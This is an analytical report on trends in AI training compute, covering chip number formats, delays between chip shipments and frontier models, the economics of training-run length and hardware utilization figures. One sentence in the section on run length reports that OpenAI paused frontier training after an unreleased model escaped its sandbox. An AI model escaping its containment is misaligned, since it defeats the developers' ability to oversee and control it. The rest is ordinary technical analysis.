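In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar rose only 1.6-fold in more than nine years. Most of the improvement in AI chips came from circuits built for the arithmetic that AI needs.

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor core does this in a long series of small steps, fetching an instruction and moving the numbers into place for each one. A matrix unit, which NVIDIA calls a tensor core, multiplies two small blocks of numbers with a single instruction, so more of the chip's area and time goes into arithmetic. Using numbers with fewer bits also helps, because they need smaller circuits and less memory.

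The V100, which followed the P100 in 2017, shows the gains from lower precision and from matrix units separately. It peaks at 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about twice that in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Its matrix units raise the 16-bit peak another fourfold, to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Across the chips in its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that matrix units made 16-bit arithmetic about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. On the H100, the gains were 15-fold and 30-fold. Ordinary 32-bit speed doubles every 2.3 years, so it would take more than eight years to rise 13-fold.

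Each of these gains can happen only once. Suppose chips get 1.3x faster each year in any given format, and a developer doubles peak speed in the third year by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Growth is then 2.6x in that year and 1.3x in every other year. The average over six years is 1.46x, but growth would continue at that average only if shorter numbers doubled speed again every six years. Developers have few such moves left, because after 4-bit numbers only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1.

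New number formats also take years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. Each of the two main 16-bit formats was used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If 8-bit training followed the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028. The largest developers are probably ahead of this schedule, since early adopters of past formats were often close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major AI companies already use 8-bit formats widely for training.

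Shorter number formats speed up training by less than the chips' specifications suggest. NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion parameters on GB200s and measured 1,165 trillion useful operations a second per chip with 16-bit numbers. Training was 1.33 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 1.59 times as fast with 4-bit numbers, though the chips' peak speeds in those formats are two and four times as high. Parts of the work don't speed up with shorter numbers, and in the 4-bit test NVIDIA kept the model's last four layers in 16-bit. Very short numbers can also make training unstable. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025) found this problem in some of the new formats, as well as ways to reduce it.

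### How the choice of peak speed moves the gain

The gain from training in a new number format counts as higher utilization if an analyst keeps using the chip's 16-bit peak speed, and as higher chip speed if the analyst switches to the new format's peak. An analyst who always uses the fastest format a chip supports counts the gain from the year the chip arrives, even if nobody trains in that format yet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used 16-bit speeds for its main results because counting 8-bit speeds in the early 2020s would have made clusters look more powerful for training than they were at the time.

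Counting bit-operations means multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in the format, so a shorter format usually doesn't raise a chip's score. An H100 does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but each counts for half as much, so it scores about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in both formats. This method fails when a manufacturer makes one format disproportionately fast, as NVIDIA appears to have done with the GB300.

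The GB200 and GB300 have the same 16-bit peak, and each counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so their 8-bit peaks are also about the same. But the prices and performance per dollar in the sales-weighted study imply that the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast. The extra speed must come from formats shorter than 8 bits. The GB300 costs about 16% more, so developers training in 16-bit or 8-bit get less peak speed per dollar from it than from the GB200.

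The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, so counting it at the GB200's speed lowers that quarter's average from 2.32 to 1.91, and the fitted growth in price-performance from 1.49x to about 1.4x a year. For training, the lower growth rate is probably the better estimate, and it is close to the 1.39x for chip models up to 2023.

Even in the right format, a chip's peak speed per dollar can be very different from the useful work it does per dollar. NVIDIA reported that GB200 systems trained the largest model in an industry benchmark three times as fast as its previous generation, at nearly twice the performance per dollar. This is close to the 1.9x calculated from chip prices and specifications, but it is a manufacturer's result on a carefully tuned test. Microsoft's GB200s did only 16% more useful work per second in training MAI-Base-1 than Meta's H100s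 did in training Llama 3.1 405B. Because a GB200 costs about 1.3 times as much as an H100, that would mean less useful work per dollar, although the two models differ too much for a fair test.

Memory is one reason for such gaps. In the 2023 study, chips' memory capacity and the speed of reading from memory doubled only about every four years, much more slowly than arithmetic speed. As arithmetic speeds up more than memory does, chips run short of data more easily.

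### From first shipments to a frontier model

New chips affect the growth of training compute only once developers release models trained on them. The table compares the date each chip first shipped with the release date of an early, large model trained on it. Public records rarely show which frontier model was the first trained on a given chip, so most of the gaps between these dates are upper limits on the delay.

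| Chip | First shipments | Early large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | at most 35 months |
| A100 | June 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 (chip type from leaks) | at most 33 months |
| H100 | by October 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 21 months at most |
| GB200 | late 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (with older chips) | 12 to 14 months |
| GB200 | late 2024 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (GB200 only) | 14 to 16 months |
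| TPU v4 | announced May 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | about 11 months |
| TPU v7 | second half of 2025 | Gemini, version not stated, by November 2025 | a few months |
| Trainium2 | late 2024 | Claude, version not stated, by October 2025 | about 10 months |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | none disclosed | – |

The shipment dates for recent chips come mostly from Epoch AI. The date for the V100 is its release date, which may be earlier than its first large shipments.

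The gaps for NVIDIA's chips appear to shrink from almost three years to little more than one, but this is weak evidence of faster adoption. The early lags may have been much shorter, because neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 is likely to have been the first frontier model trained on its chip. The recent lags may have been longer. OpenAI confirmed in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that it had trained the model on GB200 systems, but not how much compute it used, so the model may not rank among the ten largest of its time. If neither it nor GPT-5.2 does, the lag for Blackwell was longer. GPT-5.5 is a stronger candidate because, according to NVIDIA, the infrastructure that produced it included the first cluster of 100,000 GB200s, which NVIDIA and OpenAI had brought into service together.

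Some delay is unavoidable. A developer has to install and connect the chips and get its software working on them before starting a training run that lasts months. Post-training and safety tests follow. The developer may also wait until it has enough of the new chips to serve the finished model to users.

Google can shorten the delay because it designs its chips alongside the models that will run on them. PaLM came out in April 2022, a month before Google let cloud customers try the TPU v4 chips it was trained on. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025), a post by two Google engineers published only months after production of the TPU v7 began, describes that chip as the hardware behind models like Gemini, including for large-scale training. But the post doesn't name a version of Gemini, and "behind" could mean that the chips handled only part of the training.

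Anthropic was using Amazon's Trainium2 chips to build and run its Claude models by around October 2025, when Amazon had nearly half a million of them running. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was training and serving Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips. Neither company has said which Claude model was the first to train on them.

### What a shorter lag can add

The growth trend depends more on the average age of the chips in all frontier runs than on when the first model is trained on a new chip. Older chips stay in use for years. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, the V100 and later ones, that developers had apparently stopped using for frontier training. The median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. xAI trained Grok 3 on H100s and released it 28 months after that chip began shipping, when the GB200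 was already on sale.

The effect of the lag on growth is simple to calculate. If the speed of new chips grows by a factor of g each year and training runs use chips that are L years old, then

**speed of the chips in use = speed of the newest chips ÷ gᴸ**

Suppose chip performance improves by a factor of g = 1.4 a year and new chips are used after a lag of two years. The newest chips are always 1.96 times faster than the ones in use, but both improve by 1.4x a year. A long lag therefore lowers the level of training compute without changing its growth rate.

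Cutting the lag from two years to one gives developers a one-time gain, making the chips in use 1.4 times as fast as they would otherwise have been. If developers took four years to cut the lag, the speed of the chips in use would grow about 1.52x a year during those years and then return to growing 1.4x a year. If the lag grew by a year instead, the chips in use would be slower by the same factor of 1.4.

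The factor of 1.4 is an average over many runs, and the gain for a single run can be larger or smaller. A developer that starts using new chips a year earlier may get GB200s instead of H100s, and so 2.5 times the peak speed. If no new generation came out that year, it may gain nothing.

The delay before new chips are used can't fall below zero, so shortening a 21-month delay can raise chip speed by at most a factor of 1.8. That equals about five months of growth in frontier training compute.

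The long-term trends suggest that the average lag has not changed much. The chips in frontier models have become 1.41x faster each year since 2018, while AI chips in general have become 1.38x faster each year at 16-bit precision. If both estimates were exact, the average lag would have fallen by about half a year over seven years. But the difference between them is well within their uncertainty, and they treat number formats differently. If developers have been adopting new chips sooner, the effect on the growth of training compute has been too small to detect.

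## How long training runs last and how long they can last

Developers have not only bought more and faster chips but also run them for longer. In 2019 Facebook trained RoBERTa Large, one of the largest models at the time, in five days. By 2023 OpenAI needed about 95 days to train GPT-4. Estimates of how fast training runs have lengthened depend heavily on which models are included.

| Models | Period | Growth in length a year |
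|---|---|---|
| Notable models, without fine-tuned ones | since 2010 | 1.2x |
| Notable models | since 2010 | 1.26x |
| Five largest language models at release | since 2020 | 1.4x (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x) |
| Ten largest models of any kind at release | since 2018 | 1.53x (10th to 90th percentile 1.37x to 1.71x) |

The 1.26x figure comes from EPRI and the others from Epoch AI. Training runs for notable models have lengthened slowly because many of these models are small and their developers had no reason to train for months. In Epoch AI's list of training times, a Google DeepMind weather model from 2025 took three days, and a 2023 robotics system from Intel took less than an hour. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compiled 95 runs and found no relationship on average between a run's year and its length. Only the longest run of each year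 tended to get longer.

The two frontier samples differ mainly in where they start. The top ten since 2018 include runs from 2018 and 2019 that took only days, so the trend line starts low and climbs steeply. By 2020 large language models already took weeks to train, with Google's Meena taking 30 days and GPT-3 an estimated 15. Epoch AI had training times for 38 models in the top-five language model sample. Its range for that sample overlaps with its range for the top ten, so the gap between 1.4x and 1.53x could also be chance.

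### About three months since GPT-4

Growth rates fitted to a whole period don't show what has happened to the largest training runs since 2023. Epoch AI's list has six models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Release | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 |
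| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

The length of these training runs shows no upward trend. If runs had lengthened 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days to train.

These figures are rough, though. EPRI suggests that Grok 3 trained for about 120 days, counting from when xAI's cluster came online to the end of pre-training. Meta's published speeds imply that Llama 3.1 405B took 67 productive days, or up to about 75 calendar days, rather than 89. An error of a third in a run's length is as large as ten months of growth at 1.4x a year. But even if Grok 3 took 120 days, the length of the largest runs grew only 1.13x a year after GPT-4, so growth had probably slowed well before 2025.

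Some runs have lasted much longer, mostly at developers with smaller clusters. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days, nearly twice as long as GPT-4, with less than a fifth of the compute. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 117 days and used slightly more compute than GPT-3. The longest run on the list, at 296 days, trained OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019.

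Disclosures from 2026 don't show whether the largest runs have started lengthening again. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open model releases or groups of releases and found that only two met their criterion for reporting how long development took. Some developers reported chip-hours but gave too little detail about the method or the training stage.

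Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 is an exception. Its pre-training took 510 hours, or 21 days, according to *MAI-1*, a technical note on the model. Microsoft AI then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, which would have added at least two days at the same speed. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam took four weeks. Both runs were far smaller than Grok 4's, so they are weak evidence of how long frontier runs last.

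A training run can also last longer on the calendar without using more compute. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If a developer interrupts a run for two months and then resumes it, a trend based on start and end dates will include those months as training time.

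### Why starting later can give a better model

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives an economic argument that runs can't keep getting longer. In it, a developer has a fixed budget for chips and a fixed date on which training must end. The developer can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms.

Suppose that chips per dollar and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The developer uses whatever is available at the start for the whole run. What it gets by the end date is then

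**effective compute = constant × e^(g × start) × (end − start)**

Effective compute here means operations weighted by how much the training method gets out of each one. To find the best start, take the derivative with respect to the start date and set it to zero:

**e^(g × start) × [g × (end − start) − 1] = 0**

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be, and the best length is

**end − start = 1 ÷ g**

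The optimal length of a training run does not depend on its end date. A developer aiming for 2027 and one aiming for 2030 should train for equally long if g stays the same.

The result also makes sense without calculus. If g is 1.40 a year, delaying the start by one day improves the chips and algorithms by about 0.38%. In a 100-day run, losing that day cuts training time by 1%, which outweighs the improvement. In a 500-day run, the loss is only 0.2%, so the developer should wait. The gain and loss balance at about 261 days.

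Because improvements in chips and algorithms multiply, g is the sum of the natural logarithms of their annual growth factors. In its update, Epoch AI used growth of 1.35x a year in hardware price-performance and 3x a year in algorithms. With 3x growth in algorithms, developers each year need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance.

**g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40**

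**1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months**

The 90% interval for the best run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from algorithmic progress, which makes up nearly four-fifths of g and could be anywhere from 2x to 6x a year. If hardware improves 1.35x a year, the best length would be 12.1 months with algorithmic progress of 2x a year and 5.7 months with 6x.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated 14 to 15 months, for the same reason. They used an older estimate from image recognition, where algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. They called this the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that some algorithmic progress was faster. Their hardware rate of 1.32x a year was almost the same as the updated one.

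A developer that waits may not gain a smooth 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* emphasises two large changes: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and 2018, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. The Transformer's benefit also grew with scale. If progress comes in jumps like these, a developer that waits eight months may gain a great deal or nothing.

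Not every developer has access to the best methods, either. The start-up Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. A gain of that size could make a rival's half-finished run obsolete. But the rival would benefit from waiting only if it could find or copy the method, which the model assumes it can.

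### When the trend reaches the limit

Epoch AI extended the 1.4x annual growth in training time and found that it would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On that trend, a leading run in December 2026 would take about 225 days. None of the six largest models on Epoch AI's list took even half that long to train, so runs may well reach the limit later than 2027, if they reach it at all.

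EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow only 10% to 20% a year until 2030. At 15%, a 100-day run in 2025 would become a 200-day run in 2030, still short of the limit. Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to the pace of innovation, which makes it better for developers to finish one model quickly and start the next.

In the model, developers have another reason to stop early, because extra months add very little effective compute near the best length. If a run lasts a fraction x of the best length, its effective compute is x × e^(1 − x) times the maximum.

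| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 71% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 500 days | 77% |

Extending a run from six months to 8.6 gains about 6%. Almost any drawback the model leaves out, such as the risk of a failed run or the loss of chips for other work, would outweigh that gain. The 8.6-month limit is therefore better read as a maximum than as a target for developers.

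### Changing the chips or the method during a run

The simple model fixes the hardware and the algorithm at the start. The table below relaxes these assumptions and adds growing budgets. The updated figures use Epoch AI's rates for chips and algorithms. For budgets, they use the growth of 2.4x a year that Cottier and colleagues found in the amortized cost of frontier models.

| What a developer gains by waiting | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, updated rates |
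|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Better algorithms | 22 months | 10.9 months |
| Better chips and algorithms | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Better chips and algorithms, and a larger budget | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |
| The same, but the developer adds chips during the run | 10.2 months | 6.9 months |

A growing budget makes the best training run shorter if the developer has to buy all its chips at the start, because waiting lets it buy a bigger cluster. If it can add chips during the run, it can start without waiting and spend new money as it comes in. Epoch AI thinks developers can do this with some engineering effort, so it left budget growth out of the 8.6-month estimate.

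The simple model somewhat overestimates the best length of a training run if the developer adds chips during the run but keeps the algorithm fixed. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026. A developer that starts a little later loses some work from the chips it already has, but none from the chips that arrive later. It can also start with a better algorithm, which improves the work of every chip, including the later ones. Waiting is therefore worth more than in the simple model, and the best length falls from 8.6 months to about seven at the updated rates.

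Microsoft's laboratory had H100s, GB200s and GB300s, but it kept the main run for MAI-Base-1 on GB200s at one site to avoid instability. Switching hardware partway through a run can also make it longer. Members of the research collective EleutherAI told the LessWrong researchers that this happened with GPT-4, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Improving the algorithm during a run would raise the limit much more. In the LessWrong discussion of *The longest training run*, readers pointed out that developers regularly save a run's state and can resume from it with a new learning method. If a developer could adopt every improvement this way, only the chips would go out of date, and the best length for a run would rise to 3.3 years.

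Some improvements are easy to adopt midway through a run, such as a better data mixture for the final stage, but changes to the model's structure are much harder. While developing MAI-Base-1, Microsoft increased the number of layers from 54 to 78 and the number of expert blocks per sparse layer from 192 to 512. These and other changes let the model reach the same quality with about 1.7 times less training compute. Microsoft needed a new run to benefit, because a half-trained 54-layer model can't easily be converted to the new design. The true limit on run length is probably somewhat above the figure for a fixed algorithm, but far below three years.

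### Earlier models and reinforcement learning

If xAI built Grok 4 on the pre-trained model behind Grok 3, its training took about ten months, from September 2024 to its release in July 2025. That is longer than the 8.6-month limit, but xAI didn't have to wait ten months for a product because it released Grok 3 in the meantime. A developer can keep building on one base model as long as the next improvement costs less than starting again.

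Long reinforcement-learning stages can lengthen a training run because each of their thousands of steps builds on the last, but separate stages can run in parallel. Microsoft shortened the process by training three specialist models at once, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on their output and finished with a short stage of reinforcement learning. If three such stages took four weeks each, running them in parallel would save eight weeks.

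Microsoft also found a way to keep the results of reinforcement learning when it updated the base model. It used self-distillation, in which a model learns from the output of an earlier version, to resume from roughly where it had stopped. Reinforcement learning can then continue while another team replaces the base model, which makes the length of a single run hard to define. Because overlapping stages take less elapsed time, a trend in elapsed time would show shorter training even if the chips did more work.

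### Do developers choose the length this way?

The LessWrong researchers tested whether past runs fit the economic model. If developers balanced training time against better hardware, they should mostly have used recent chips. But the average run used a GPU that was 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the computing speed it got per dollar. For runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years. Under the model, longer runs in a given year should also have tended to use worse hardware, but they did not.

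The researchers also found that longer runs got much more compute per dollar of purchase price, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. This is good evidence that developers weren't maximising compute per dollar. It isn't evidence against the upper limit, because the model itself predicts that a run well below the best length would gain from more time.

The researchers were more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, but they considered most of its upper limits plausible. Their own rough estimate, based on the longest run in their data, was that few runs before 2030 would last more than six months.

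Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that competition can enforce the limit even if nobody calculates it, because the developer that happens to train for close to the best length will release the model with the most compute. But this argument holds only among companies with similar budgets. xAI trained Grok 3 on about four times as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and an advantage that large matters far more than training for a few months too long or too short.

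A more serious problem is that the model charges the chips' whole purchase price to one run, even though the company can later use them to train the next model or serve customers. This makes a short run look wasteful. If the company pays only for the hours it uses, as when renting, a short run on many chips costs no more than a long run on few. It should then wait as long as possible before starting and train quickly on a very large cluster, limited mainly by how many chips can work together efficiently. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge this for rented hardware. Charging the full price to one run makes 8.6 months too high rather than too low for many developers.

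Competition over release dates also discourages long training runs. EPRI lists eight major models that four companies released between March 2024 and February 2025. A company that trained for nine months during that period would have seen several rivals' models come out before its own. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI, wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. Sevilla still expected an upper limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

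### How much longer runs can still add

Lengthening runs from 100 days to 8.6 months would multiply training time by about 2.6, and compute by the same factor if the chips and their utilization stayed the same. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for the limit give factors of 1.9 and 4.3. If leading runs already take 120 days, as EPRI suggests for Grok 3, the central estimate falls to 2.2.

Developers can get this 2.6-fold gain from longer runs only once. Frontier training compute, growing at 4.2x a year, increases by the same factor in about eight months. If developers spread the gain over five years, longer runs would multiply training compute by 1.21 a year, close to the top of EPRI's forecast. If run length grew by 10% a year, it would increase only 1.6-fold by 2030.

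The benefit to the finished model would be smaller than 2.6x. To finish on the same date, a developer would have to start 161 days earlier, with chips that offer about 1.14 times less performance per dollar, so its compute would rise 2.3-fold on the same budget. Its algorithms would also be about 1.6 times less efficient, so effective compute would rise only 1.4-fold, even though the run would occupy the whole cluster for more than five extra months.

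## How much of the hardware's peak speed training runs achieve

The most arithmetic a training run could do is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and the length of the run. EPRI finds that most large runs achieve 30% to 40% of that maximum. Published figures range from under 20% to over 50%, partly because engineers count different things.

### What utilization counts

Engineers usually report model FLOP utilization, or MFU. It counts only the arithmetic that the model requires and divides it by what the chips could have done at peak speed:

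**utilization = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)**

Hardware FLOP utilization, or HFU, also counts repeated work. To correct the model's parameters, a chip needs the intermediate results of the prediction pass. If these don't fit in memory, the developer can have the chip discard them and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. Repeating the whole prediction pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, making HFU about a third higher than MFU.

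*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a test on A100 chips with a model the size of GPT-3. Each training step took 18.1 seconds with full recomputation, and 13.8 seconds with more efficient memory use and only a few repeated calculations that take little compute. MFU therefore rose from about 39% to 51%, while HFU stayed at 52% or 53%. The chips calculated about as fast as before, but fewer of the calculations were repeats. MFU is the right measure for the growth of training compute, because repeated calculations don't train a bigger model.

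Both measures usually describe a run while it is going well. Goodput accounts for interruptions by measuring the share of wall-clock time spent on training steps that count toward the final model.

Over its whole training run, Reflection's Beam achieved a utilization of 12.8%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 6,144 GB300 chips running for 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds, and a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. At that peak, the chips could have done 2.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the model, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, needed 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

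Reflection reports an MFU of 21% in steady training and 18% on average, including the slow periods after restarts. Goodput was 77%, and multiplying it by the average MFU of 18% gives 13.9%, close to the result of the formula. An analyst could fairly record Beam's utilization as 21%, 18% or 13%.

The choice matters when someone uses utilization to estimate a missing figure. Epoch AI's assumed range of 15% to 35% for pre-training would put Beam's pre-training at 1.1 to 2.5 million chip-hours, but it took 3.2 million. Beam's reinforcement learning therefore used a little over twice as many chip-hours as its pre-training, while the estimate would imply three to seven times as many.

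The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows Google's method for PaLM and adds a term for it:

**operations per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × text length**

Here, width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Reflection left attention out of its MFU calculation because it was only about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pre-training. Attention's share grows with the length of the text, so leaving it out must account for some of the drop in reported MFU to 7.7% in a later stage with texts of 512,000 tokens.

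The calculated share of peak speed for DeepSeek-V3's training depends on how attention is counted. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the simple formula gives 35% of the 16-bit peak. Adding attention raises this to 39%, and also counting comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use, raises it to 44%. Against the 8-bit peak, the range is 17% to 22%.

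Reported MFU can also be wrong because of a calculation error. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at NVIDIA that reported an MFU of 54%, when the corrected figure was 18%. The software had calculated MFU as if the expert blocks of a sparse model worked on data four times as wide as they really did.

### Reported values

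The table gives the speed of each run and test as a share of its chips' 16-bit peak. Two of the tests come from NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) and Tao, Bhagia and colleagues' *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). Both papers deal with sparse models built from expert blocks, usually called mixture-of-experts models.

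| Run or test | Utilization | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 20% | Speed supplied by OpenAI |
| PaLM (2022) | 46% | MFU |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 32% to 36% | Leaked, unconfirmed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 38% to 43% | MFU in three setups |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 35% to 44% | 8-bit training; range from the treatment of attention |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 19% | Productive hours only |
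| Beam (2026) | 21%; 13% | Steady training; whole run |
| Test: GPT-3-sized model on 64 A100s (2022) | 51% | MFU |
| Test: DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200s (2026) | 42% | 8-bit training |
| Test: 1.2-trillion-parameter model on up to 512 B300s (2026) | 38% | 8-bit training, with recomputation |

Utilization more than doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM, but none of the later runs clearly beat PaLM. The two runs from 2026 had much lower utilization. Both trained sparse models, but sparsity can't be the whole reason, because DeepSeek-V3 is also sparse. The tests suggest that sparse models can reach about 40% on the newest chips. However, the tests used a few hundred chips, and NVIDIA's testing forced every expert block to receive the same number of tokens, which doesn't happen in a real run.

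Averages across all of a company's chips are even lower. Pedersen and colleagues found that training on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35% to 50% they consider healthy. xAI's MFU was around 11% across roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival told the outlet that most competitors found it hard to pass 40%. Company-wide averages include small experiments and badly configured jobs. One robotics team at NVIDIA, for example, raised its utilization 2.5-fold by switching off a debugging option. The 11% figure is therefore weak evidence of how xAI's largest runs perform.

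### Where the rest of the peak goes

Communication between chips greatly reduces training speed, especially the traffic to and from the experts in sparse models. NVIDIA found that this traffic could take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3 without optimization. Communication also uses processing units that could otherwise do calculations. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of these units on each H800 for communication, and the closely related H100 has 132. Engineers try to hide the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time, but Tao and colleagues found that this can slow the calculations by more time than it saves.

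Moving data to and from memory also takes time. Chips' high peak speeds apply to matrix multiplications, which NVIDIA measured at about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the remaining time goes to steps that do little arithmetic relative to the data they move. Sparse models also split their arithmetic into many small multiplications, which use the chip less efficiently, and the processor that issues instructions can fail to keep up.

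These losses occur because the arithmetic in a sparse model depends on its active parameters, while the memory it needs depends on all of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for one token. Low utilization can still be worthwhile. A developer that halves its utilization but cuts the arithmetic by nine-tenths finishes training in a fifth of the time on the same chips.

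A training run that is short of memory has to recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every layer saved nearly two-thirds of the memory for intermediate results but reduced training speed by about a fifth. In mixture-of-experts models, memory needs are hard to plan for because the experts receive uneven amounts of data. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes a system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that the memory for intermediate results can suddenly rise by a factor of 1.5 or more.

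With pipeline parallelism, chips also sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. For DeepSeek-V3, this took 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step, or 10%.

Even a chip that only multiplies matrices falls short of its peak, because power and heat limits slow its clock. An H100's specified peak is based on 1,830 million cycles a second. During sustained multiplication of large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1,352 million, which caps utilization at about 74%. Meta saw training speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day as midday heat slowed the chips.

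### Failures and restarts

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, of which 419 were unplanned. It traced about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Automatic systems handled almost all the interruptions, and only three needed substantial work by staff. Meta kept the run training more than 90% of the time, so interruptions lowered its utilization from about 40% to no less than 36%.

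Reflection lost more time despite using fewer chips. Beam's pre-training needed 103 recoveries, about one every five hours. The median recovery reached its first new training step in 9.7 minutes, but the chips then took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of their normal speed. A typical restart set training back about an hour in all, and 19 times the run crashed again before it was back to full speed. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.

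For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched the run with fixes such as better fault detection and a different schedule for saving progress. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%. Developers can evidently recover much of this loss through engineering, at least on a cluster of this size.

Utilization figures usually omit spare chips. Reflection trained on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight for replacements and less urgent work. Counting those eight would lower Beam's overall utilization from 12.8% to 11.4%.

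### Generating text during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from that token takes another six. Generation takes fewer because it has no backward pass, but it uses most of the hardware. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection had 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text for every chip that updated the model.

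Besides waiting for memory, many of the chips that generate text wait for each other, because a few attempts run far longer than the rest. In the workloads *ROSE* (2026) examines, three-quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation stage. If the system updates the model only after every attempt has ended, the chips that finish early sit idle. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that generation took 50% to 76% of each training step and that the chips doing it were idle for 17% to 57% of that time. Waiting for outside tools, such as a search, adds to the delay, and *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that idle periods can then exceed half of the total running time.

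*TIDE* (2026) puts the combined loss from idle and inefficiently used chips at 17% to 40% of GPU-hours in the cases it studied. Removing all of this loss would let the same chips do 1.2 to 1.7 times as much work. They would still run far below their peak speed, because the loss is measured against the best achievable rate of generation, which memory limits. Some developers, including Reflection, reduce the waiting but don't eliminate it by letting generation continue while other chips update the model.

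### Why better hardware can lower utilization

Utilization falls whenever peak speed rises faster than useful speed. NVIDIA's tests with DeepSeek-V3 show how much the number format matters.

| Chip and format | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of peak in the format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 37% | 19% |
| GB200, 16-bit | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 34% | 34% |
| GB200, 8-bit | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | 42% | 21% |
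| GB300, 8-bit | 1.23 × 10¹⁵ | 49% | 25% |

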